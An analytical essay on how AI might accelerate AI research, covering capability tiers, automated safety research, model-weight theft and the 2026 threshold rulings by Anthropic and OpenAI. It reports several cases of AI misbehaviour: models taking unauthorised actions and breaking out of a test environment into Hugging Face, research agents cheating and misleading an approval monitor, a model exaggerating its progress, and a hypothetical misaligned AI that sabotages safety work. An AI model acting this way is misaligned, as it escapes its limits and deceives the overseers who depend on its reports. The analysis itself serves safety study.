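Trials on a fixed task could show whether each new model helps researchers more than the last one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. A single comparison can't show a trend. Further trials would support a fast passage between tiers if they found equally large gains between models released closer and closer together, and a slow one if the gains shrank. They would also have to use other tasks, including some whose results are harder to check than a script's running time.

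Anthropic could test Tadepalli's explanation against its records of experiment compute. If that compute grew at its usual rate while progress doubled, then AI labour probably caused most of the acceleration, and the feedback is strong. If it grew much faster than usual, the company may struggle to repeat the acceleration without buying chips that quickly again.

Cotra's argument also implies a prediction that outsiders could check. If the pace stays at double the old rate while staff report ever larger boosts, AI is improving only about fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, and the tiers won't arrive close together. If the pace rises to three or four times the old rate without a matching rise in computing power, AI's improvement is more than making up for that difficulty.

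If AI labour now decides the pace of progress, the companies with the best internal models should pull away from the rest. Tadepalli notes that Google DeepMind caught up during 2026, at least in its public models, even though its internal models seemed weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A few more such recoveries would suggest that talent and chips still matter more than AI assistance.

Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test of open-ended research with newer models. If reviewers start accepting the models' papers within a few months of AI taking over a company's coding, the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive soon after the automated coder. If reviewers are still rejecting them two years later, companies will have had time to study automated coders before AI takes over the rest of the research.

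## Whether earlier tiers make later systems safer or more dangerous

Transformatively useful AI is AI capable enough that using it widely would substantially reduce the risk from later systems. It would also speed up their development. A company with a 10x AI might finish years of safety research in months, or it might reach the next tier in that time with the research barely begun.

Testing a model can't show whether it has reached this milestone, because that depends on what later systems will need. Someone who thinks better monitoring would be enough could place the milestone below 10x AI, while someone who thinks alignment needs a new theory of how AI systems learn might place it near top-expert-dominating AI. Reaching the milestone also depends on how people use the AI, since a system that could do excellent safety research doesn't lower risks while people use it for unrelated work,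 such as writing advertisements.

### What an earlier tier can do for safety

Some of the help from earlier systems is defensive. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki says the need to defend against other AI is the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He expects AI agents to be able to break into all but the most secure computer systems, which leaves only a short time to secure the critical ones with the best models available. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and is investing in using its own models to run simulated attacks on its research systems.

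Earlier models also reveal problems while the damage is still limited. In one of two incidents reported in late July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Until then, it had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. Without the break-in, the gap in monitoring might have lasted until a more dangerous model was in training.

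Good behavior in an earlier model is weaker evidence of how later models will behave. Pachocki warns that AI systems may fail to apply their trained values in unfamiliar situations, and that smarter systems face more of these situations. Some failures may therefore first appear in a model that is already dangerous.

### The hope for automated safety research

Researchers hope for even more from AI that does safety research itself. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith argues that on the way to much more capable AI, people need to be able to develop each new level of capability safely, track and forecast the risks, and hold development back when necessary. He wants people to use frontier AI labour "differentially" to strengthen these abilities, so that safety benefits more than capabilities do. In his follow-up essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he says people should "try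 extremely hard" to do this.

The best argument for his view is that companies will use AI for capabilities research in any case. Once AI does most of that work, a safety team that relied on human labour alone would fall further behind every month.

Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI can greatly strengthen these abilities but can't yet take power from people. This range would lie between transformatively useful AI and takeover-capable AI, but it may not exist. One reader of *AI for AI safety* pointed out that treating capability as a single scale is an oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model, and that an AI's safety depends on much more than its capability. An AI that was superb at hacking but not yet any good at alignment research could be takeover-capable before it was transformatively useful.

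OpenAI has made automated safety research part of its plan. Pachocki says the company wants to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment, and find ways for people to stay involved as AI improves itself. OpenAI's target date for the researcher is March 2028, according to Fortune (2026). The company has put off making its models better at mathematics research because Pachocki considers work on the automated researcher more urgent.

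He thinks that researchers lack a satisfactory theory of how AI systems generalise from their training and probably can't develop one soon without more powerful AI. He also points out that past advances in alignment were closely tied to general progress in AI. For example, developers could monitor a model's written reasoning only once they had models that reasoned in writing. If this pattern continues, holding back AI development would also delay some of the research needed to make AI safe.

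But the same example also supports the opposite conclusion, because more capable AI made this safeguard possible and is now weakening it. Pachocki acknowledges that alignment may not improve fast enough relative to intelligence, and he believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

### How much faster safety work has to go

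We can calculate when AI's help with safety work outweighs the time lost to faster progress. Greenblatt's central guess in 2024 was that a 10x AI makes overall progress 3.2 times as fast. At that rate, a tier that would have been 12 months away at the old pace would arrive in 12 / 3.2 = 3.75 months. The table shows how much safety work fits into that time, in months of work at the old speed.

| How much AI speeds up safety work | Safety work done before the next tier |
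|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.75 months |
| 2 times | 7.5 months |
| 3.2 times | 12 months |
| 10 times | 37.5 months |

AI must speed up safety research by more than 3.2 times for researchers to get more done before the next tier than they would have if the AI had never existed. If it only doubled their speed, they would get less done.

The 10x label doesn't guarantee a tenfold speed-up for safety work, because safety experiments need chips too. Under Greenblatt's 2026 formula, ten times the labour with the same computing power makes research about 3.5 times as fast and overall progress 2.7 times as fast, which shortens the original 12-month gap to 4.4 months. If safety research follows the same formula, about 16 months' worth at the original pace would fit into that time. A company could easily lose this gain of a third by giving safety researchers a smaller share of the AI and the chips.

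The calculation also assumes that all safety work is research that AI can speed up. A parliament that needs a year to pass a law would still need that long, but it would have less than four months before the next tier. Some problems appear only after people have used a model for a long time, and AI wouldn't shorten that time either.

The break-even point also doesn't show how much safety work is enough. A twofold speed-up delivers a safeguard in time if it needs six months of work at the old speed, but even 37.5 months' worth of work falls far short if the safeguard needs ten years.

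The gap between tiers doesn't have to shrink, though. If a company had the 10x AI but kept the next tier 12 months away, a tenfold speed-up would let it do 120 months' worth of safety work in that time. This is the most attractive version of Carlsmith's proposal, but it requires the company to give up most of the speed its AI makes possible.

### Where automated researchers already do well

The best evidence that AI can do useful safety research comes from an experiment at Anthropic. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. For each behavior, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing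 their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. The agents were not allowed to train the small models on answers from a stronger model, and the experiment excluded any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities.

The agents worked to improve scores on three to five tests per failure. The best-scoring methods also reduced all ten failures on another test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

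For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the results and the researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Starting the agents on human ideas also did not improve their results.

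Chen and colleagues also tried using a weaker model to align a stronger one, which is closer to the ultimate goal of automated safety research. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the early Opus to 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging, though the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix.

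Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but some built training data that imitated the tests or tried to mislead the monitor that approved their plans. None of this affected the reported results. Chen and colleagues note, however, that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

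They also worry that alignment research will speed up less than capabilities research. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took only half an hour of training. More serious failures may appear only after an AI has worked independently for days, and observing them reliably could take many long runs. The speed-up for safety work could then fall below the break-even point just as the models became more dangerous.

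### Research that nobody can score

Every result in that experiment depended on having a test for the problem. Many questions in AI safety have no test, including whether a model will keep behaving well once it no longer needs people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026), cited by Chen and colleagues, argues that automating such research can be dangerous because human judgment is flawed and errors may go unnoticed. A company might then release a model based on incorrect safety research. A misaligned AI could exploit this by doing honest work on capabilities, where people can easily check the results, and subtly bad work on safety.

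*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured one part of this problem, whether AI can tell a better safety research proposal from a worse one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Using only judgments in which the researchers had strong confidence, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimate that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

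Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably. But the results suggest that a model can be very good at other work without being a good judge of research.

The test may underestimate both people and AI. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable seemed to think very briefly and couldn't search the web. Fable also scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. The answers counted as correct are only what researchers preferred, since nobody carried out the research to see which proposals worked.

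The human scores are a problem too. Baig and colleagues estimated that agreement between researchers was only 53% before discussion and before the team selected the clearest cases. If experts disagree this much about which research is worth doing, they may also struggle to judge a large volume of finished research from an AI.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to comparing AI's ideas with real research, though it isn't specifically about safety. Six models read papers published up to 2025 in four research areas and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the experimenters compared with papers from 2026. The models chose many of the same topics and general methods as people but rarely the same concrete approaches. In a blind comparison, experts rated the AI proposals much closer to the human papers in presentation than in expected success. The proposals that resembled no human paper fared worst,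 so they probably weren't good ideas that people had missed. A busy safety team would find it hard to screen proposals that look nearly as good as human work but are less likely to succeed.

Checking an AI's work can cancel most of the speed-up it provides. Suppose a safety project used to take ten months. An AI now does it in one, but people need two more months to check the result. The project takes three months, a speed-up of 3.3 times, which is barely above the break-even point of 3.2. If checking takes three months, safety work falls behind, even though the AI is ten times as fast as the people it replaced.

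### Theft at each tier

The theft of model weights also becomes more harmful at each tier. Suppose a rival with as many chips as the leading company steals its weights. On Greenblatt's 2024 figures, a stolen 3x AI would let the rival make about 19 months of progress at the old pace in the following year, and a stolen 10x AI about 38 months. A thief with fewer chips would gain less. A stolen takeover-capable AI could do irreversible harm before the thief had improved it.

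Better AI can also make models easier to steal. If agents can break into almost any system, as Pachocki expects, a company has to protect its next model from attackers who use current ones. It can use its own models for defense, and it usually has the best ones before attackers do. But strengthening security takes time, and a company that reaches the next tier three times as fast has a third of the time to do it.

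Theft would also remove much of the leader's freedom to slow down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company can use some of that lead for safety work. If a rival steals its best model, the company loses its lead and much of the time in which a 10x AI could have worked on safety.

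### Spending the gain on speed

Even a company that has kept its lead may not want to use it to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Pachocki doesn't think greatly accelerating AI research is the right choice for the research community as a whole, especially in the short term. But OpenAI is still directing its research towards self-improving AI because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier.

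Anthropic announced two limited restraints on its development of new models in November. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety research during those two weeks.

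The training delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment. Unlike a short delay, this raises the share of labour spent on safety for as long as the researchers stay there.

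The 14-day wait could matter more because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that keeping it throughout the period of rapid acceleration would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and top-expert-dominating AI by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds a 37-day delay for superintelligence. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

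Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off, an assumption he calls optimistic. Even if each wait delayed the next model by the full 14 days, six waits would add only 84 days.

The benefit depends on how much the new model speeds up safety research, as well as on the length of the delay. Two weeks of using the model only for safety would produce 20 weeks' worth of work at the old speed if it made the research ten times as fast, but only four weeks' worth if it doubled the speed. The wait is therefore most useful when AI is good at safety research, which so far has been true only for problems with a measurable score.

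Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and top-expert-dominating AI by three and a half to five months. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two before the most critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals wouldn't add that much time.

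Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough, even with AI speeding up the safety research. He thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, because the US lead is much shorter than that. If aligning superintelligence took ten years of research at the old speed, it would still take a year with an AI that made the work ten times as fast. A company that used its 10x AI to move ahead at full speed would have only 3.75 months.

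## Whether anyone can tell that a tier has been reached

A company can't decide how to divide a 10x AI's work between safety and capabilities research unless it knows it has one. In 2026 Anthropic repeatedly judged whether its models had automated AI research, and OpenAI declared that one of its models had reached the company's highest cybersecurity level. The cybersecurity question turned out to be much easier to answer.

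### Anthropic's rulings on AI research

On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's research threshold, which then meant being able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached this threshold. Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of the company's task tests that they no longer showed what it couldn't do, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

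The survey was weak evidence. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

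Five of the 16 employees at first gave some other answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. In the end, 15 employees put the chance below 50%, and one never answered the question directly. Anthropic had told employees that it would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out, and labelled the question as being about abilities it didn't expect to see. METR thought both could have nudged people towards low answers.

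METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but it relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. The evidence from public use could not have been available before the release. METR also objected that ruling out full automation isn't enough, because progress could still become dangerously fast if AI wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

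Anthropic's later rulings use the higher standard in its rewritten policy, so they don't settle whether a later model could have replaced an entry-level researcher.

In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a large jump in test scores. Anthropic's staff survey showed a 4x productivity gain, but the company estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 remained well below its human engineers, and in July it found that Claude Opus 5 wasn't close to replacing them either.

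By September the company had largely given up on task tests for this purpose, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says the most important evidence was the staff's experience of working with the model. Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how much of a job it had done, and ignored key instructions. It sometimes kept repeating an action that wasn't working. These are good reasons to think it couldn't replace a senior researcher, but they depend on the impressions of employees of the company making the ruling.

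Anthropic also has a newer test, CoBench, built from real faults that its engineers had solved. The model receives the company's code, logs and internal messages from before each fault was solved, and has to find the cause. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored lower, which is evidence that it couldn't replace them. Reaching 85% wouldn't prove that a model could, because diagnosing faults is only part of research. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Opus 5, although employees found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

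### What the trend lines could show

Anthropic assessed the acceleration half of its threshold by looking at how fast its capability index was rising. Mythos 5.1 scored about 162, compared with 160.7 for Opus 5 and 159.5 for Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that capability had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then continued to rise at its old rate.

The scores are weak evidence for that reading. The three models are only 2.5 points apart, while the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5.1 alone runs from 158 to 169. Anthropic also recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models or tests. Kaplan's later figures put the same model at 174.6, well above the September interval, so nobody can extend a trend from one version of the index with scores from another.

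Even a clear doubling wouldn't show that AI had caused it. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. It notes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. AI assistants were probably too weak then to have done much of the work, so the best score can start rising this much faster while people still do nearly all the research.

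Anthropic's internal measures of acceleration may be better, but it redacted many of them. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and that it was less sure of this than before. In its September card, Anthropic repeated the conclusion and warned that the measures lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent speed-up.

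Two months later, in November, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold, on the grounds that it expected progress to double. This doesn't strictly contradict the September ruling, because the company's stated reasons then concerned what it had already observed, and its policy also covers what it expects. A ruling on Mythos 5.1 also left out at least two other models that the company had but didn't plan to release. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, so the company may have been past it for months while publishing rulings that it was below.

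Not all outsiders were satisfied with how Anthropic handled the subject afterwards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) gave his discussion of automated research in the November system card the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI took less than four weeks to confirm that Astra met the threshold for Critical cyber capability. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. By 18 August it had preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold, and it confirmed this on 1 September.

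Astra scored 100% on a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it then found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

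This is stronger evidence than anything in Anthropic's rulings. A single working attack on a protected system proves that the model can produce one. Proving that a model lacks an ability is harder, because someone might get more out of the model with better tools or a larger budget. That is why, on 7 August, OpenAI could say only that it couldn't rule the level out. It still paused some work with Astra before the final ruling.

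The dispute was over whether other models had reached Critical first. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that several AI safety experts thought the incident already met the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, called this the plain reading of the definition, since the AI had worked by itself over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether it agreed.

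The definition is consistent with both views. A model can qualify by developing attacks "of all severity levels" on many protected systems without human help. Johnson acknowledged that this might require a more serious kind of attack than the July models had shown, such as one giving deep control of an operating system. A model can also qualify by devising and carrying out a new strategy against a well-protected target, given only a general goal. The break-in looks closer to the second description, but the definition doesn't specify how new the strategy must be or how well protected the target must be.

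Astra's results come close to meeting Johnson's stricter reading, because it gained the highest ordinary level of control over the operating system. The published examples cover only a few systems, so someone still had to judge whether Astra could do the same to "many". But few people would put a model with these results far below the Critical threshold. It is much less clear whether the July models reached it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased one, so the public may never find out. If that model was Critical, OpenAI's rule on halting development should have applied at least two weeks before it applied to Astra.

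### What shares of work and lines of code leave out

Companies publish other figures that seem to show how far AI has taken over their research. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

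AI can write 90% of the code without making people ten times as productive. If a researcher spends half their time coding, and AI takes over 90% of that coding without needing instructions or checking, the researcher becomes only about 1.8 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. A writer for Redwood Research similarly guessed that AI writing 90% of the code would make engineers less than twice as productive, partly because AI lets people produce a lot of code with very little value.

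The 45-fold increase in code has the same problem. In Kwa's simplest model, labour acceleration is the square root of the increase in code, or about 6.7x here. If each line is worth only a third as much as before, the answer falls to about 3.9x. If every useful piece of code still requires a fixed amount of other work from people, it can't exceed 2x. The same figure could therefore describe an AI well below the 3x tier or one most of the way to 10x. (Kwa had started from an eightfold increase in the second quarter. Engineers' work probably didn't become more than five times as productive in the following three months, so the two figures may count code differently or include very different kinds of it.)

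The estimate that Claude leads 26% of the work is a more meaningful measure, because it covers more than coding. If the work Claude led took no human time, staff could finish the same projects in 74% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35x. If AI also made them twice as fast at everything else, the speed-up would be 2.7x. The share alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Claude may also be leading projects that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

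The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months still shows that Anthropic's staff were using AI very differently in August than in February, even if nobody can convert the change into a multiplier.

### Estimates of the real speed-up

Several people have tried to measure the speed-up more directly. Their figures often don't share a baseline, which explains some of the disagreement.

| Estimate for 2026 | Speed-up | Compared with |
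|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess for engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic, April | 1.6x | Working without recent AI |
| Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code, second quarter | 2.5x | Working without AI |
| Anthropic's staff survey, April | 4x | Working without AI |
| Cotra's estimate from Anthropic's overall progress, autumn | About 10x | Research without much help from AI |
| METR's trial of Fable 5 | 1.8x | Working with Claude Opus 4.6 |
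| Tadepalli's reading of OpenAI's survey | 1.3x | Working with GPT-5.2 |

The first four rows are estimates of roughly the same quantity, and they range from well short of 3x AI to 10x AI. Some of the difference may be real growth between April and the autumn. But Greenblatt's guess and the staff survey both date from April and still differ by a factor of 2.5. METR suspected that the survey figure was too high, which fits its earlier finding that people overestimate how much time AI saves them.

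METR's trial is the best evidence in the table because METR assigned the models at random. Multiplying its 1.8x by Greenblatt's 1.6x probably overestimates the speed-up over working without AI. The result is about 2.9x, which would put Fable 5 almost exactly at the 3x tier. Greenblatt's guess already included internal models better than Opus 4.6, so the multiplication counts some of the improvement twice. Participants also had to make a script run faster, which is the kind of task AI does best.

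METR has also tried measuring speed-up from ordinary work instead of a trial. It asked Claude to guess how long users' tasks would have taken without AI, then compared the guesses with how long the tasks took with different Claude models. Anthropic published the preliminary results, which indicate that newer models save significantly more time. Claude's guesses correlated with known working times from an earlier study of developers, but this correlation doesn't show that the estimated speed-up is accurate. If every guess were twice the true time, the correlation would be perfect and the estimated speed-up would still be double the real one.

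A direct test of Greenblatt's definition would take all AI released since January 2023 away from some of a company's researchers and measure how much less they contributed. The test would have to run for months, because the value of an experiment often isn't clear until someone builds on it. A company in close competition is unlikely to agree to this. Even if it did, its staff would be out of practice at working without AI, and its projects would have been planned on the assumption that AI was available, so the test would exaggerate the speed-up from AI.

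### Months of work, but only on some tasks

Early in 2026, Greenblatt found that AI could often complete software projects that would take a person months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two projects he gave to AI that he thought would take a human team 3 to 30 years of total working time. With one or two hours of his guidance at the start and some later nudging, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One of the resulting programs beat or nearly beat a large commercial product in some respects, though the code was poor and the program had bugs and lacked some features.

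In all these projects, an AI could easily check its own work and didn't need new ideas. It could write a set of tests, try something, see which tests failed and try again. A bad decision usually delayed the project but didn't ruin it, because the tests eventually exposed the mistake.

Greenblatt estimated that on such tasks the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years. This was around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while he had expected it to be only about four times as long. He thought a 90% success rate would require much shorter tasks.

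The same setup did much worse on a difficult AI research problem, where people had already found most of the easy improvements. It made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It was bad at coming up with ideas and choosing between them, spent most of its time on small adjustments, and wasted time waiting for experiments to finish. When Greenblatt tried to automate small safety projects, poor judgment was again the biggest obstacle. The AI often made somewhat bad choices, or rated its work as good when it wasn't.

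He believes judgment is improving more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks. Developers can easily use reinforcement learning where a computer can score the result. Judgment in other areas seems to come mostly from pretraining, which he guesses is improving two to three times more slowly than AI overall.

Most AI research doesn't fit the easy pattern. Redwood Research lists some work that does, such as building internal tools from clear instructions, writing faster versions of existing code and running cheap experiments on prompts. But testing an idea for training a large model can require a lot of computing power, and someone has to decide whether the idea is worth testing. Greenblatt therefore expected excellent performance on easily checked software tasks to speed up research only moderately before other work became the bottleneck.

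METR found a similar pattern in Mythos 5.1 half a year later. According to Anthropic, METR gave the model a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than earlier Claude models, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. It remained below expert level on two tests that required more judgment, one on open-ended research and the other on conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

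The gap may be closing. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of what to do next with the researcher's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But progress on easily checked work has been fast too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that the new model had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising means rewriting a proof so that a computer can check every step, so this was another huge task on which an AI gets constant, reliable feedback.

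### Greenblatt's 2024 guesses against the measurements

In 2024 Greenblatt guessed that a 3x AI would handle tasks of about four hours and a 10x AI tasks of about two days, or 16 working hours. His later findings show that task length was a poor guide, because an AI's time horizon depends on which tasks are used to measure it. He estimated that time horizons were two to three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, which by his ratios would be about four to six hours on the company tasks.

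| Kind of task | Time horizon of Opus 4.6 at 50% success | Matching tier in the 2024 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Typical tasks inside an AI company | 4 to 6 hours | 3x AI |
| METR's tasks | About 12 hours | Between 3x and 10x AI |
| Easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas | About 240 hours, or six working weeks | Far beyond 10x AI |

None of these rows matches the 1.6x speed-up that Greenblatt estimated in April, when the companies also had better internal models. The row for typical company tasks comes closest, probably because those tasks are most like the work that AI has to speed up.

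The mismatch is larger for Mythos Preview. Its time horizon of at least 16 hours reached the length Greenblatt had paired with 10x AI. But by his 2026 formula, Anthropic's estimate of its own overall progress at that point implies labour acceleration of less than 5.3x, and Greenblatt's guess was much lower.

Greenblatt's pairings would look more accurate with a stricter success rate. He hadn't specified one, and an assistant that fails half the time saves much less work than one that fails a tenth of the time. In early 2026 he predicted that by the end of the year AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on easily checked tasks, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. But choosing the success rate after seeing the results would make almost any guess look right, and it wouldn't remove the difference between kinds of task.

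Someone who used task length to decide when a 10x AI had arrived would have concluded in April that it had, probably too early. If AI's judgment suddenly caught up, the same person could recognize a 10x AI too late, because research might accelerate sharply while the measured time horizon hardly changed.

### Why uneven ability breaks single-level tiers

Most tiers describe an AI with one overall level of ability. Greenblatt pictured a 3x AI as about as smart as a weak junior engineer, with much more knowledge and speed. An AI that can do months of work on one project but only a week's worth on another doesn't resemble any engineer. Two people who had tried it on different tasks could place it in different tiers even if they agreed about what it had done.

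One solution is to grade an AI by its weakest ability among those the work requires, as Greenblatt proposed for the superhuman AI researcher. This makes sense if the question is whether AI can do the work without any people. By this standard, Mythos 5.1 fell below the tier because of its poor judgment, however well it coded. But a company that waited for the weakest ability to improve might miss the danger METR described, in which AI does everything except choose the direction.

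Grading a model by its strongest ability gives earlier warnings, but too many of them. Opus 4.6 would have exceeded almost any limit based on task length if evaluators had tested it on the right software projects. A company that stopped for every such result would soon lose confidence in the limit.

Separate ratings for each kind of danger work better. OpenAI rates cybersecurity separately from self-improvement, so it could declare Astra Critical in cybersecurity without deciding whether Astra could automate research. Success at finding and exploiting software flaws is also easy to check, so models are likely to reach a dangerous level in cybersecurity early, and evaluators can confirm it quickly.

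AI research is harder to treat this way because it combines many abilities. Evaluators could rate coding, running experiments and choosing ideas separately, and most informed people might agree on the ratings. But the evaluators would still have to work out how much faster the whole research programme becomes when coding is 20 times as fast and choosing ideas is hardly faster. Greenblatt's labour multiplier is meant to capture this combined effect, which makes it more relevant than the separate ratings but much harder to measure.

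A very strong ability might also make up for a weak one. As a deliberately extreme example, Greenblatt imagines AI that completes easily checked tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people, but is no better than current AI at anything else. He thinks AI progress would accelerate massively, probably by a very different route from researchers' current one. For instance, the AI might find large improvements by running enormous numbers of tiny experiments, with little need for good judgment about which to run. It would still seem far from ready to replace the best human researchers if the tier were based on how they work.
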